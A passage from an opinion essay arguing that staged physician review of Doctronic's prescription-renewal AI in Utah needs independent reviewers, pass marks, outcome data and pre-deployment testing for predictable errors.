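Supporters of staged review can also answer that it is a form of testing, since physicians check the agent's work before it gains more freedom. I find this convincing only if the results could stop the programme, which requires independent reviewers, a stated pass mark and information about what happened to patients. The results must also apply to the version in use. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Agreement rates measured before such a change would apply only to the earlier,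 more cautious version.

Delay can also harm patients. Doctronic notes in its proposal that nearly all of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. That is a good reason to run a trial, but the trial still has to show that the service helps these patients.

These replies are good reasons to keep clinicians involved, but not to leave predictable faults for them to catch. Developers can test for tenfold doses, duplicate fluid entries and missing drug interactions before any patient is at risk, and regulators can require the results. A doctor's limited time is better spent on what the software can't observe, such as how the septic woman responds when somebody raises her legs.
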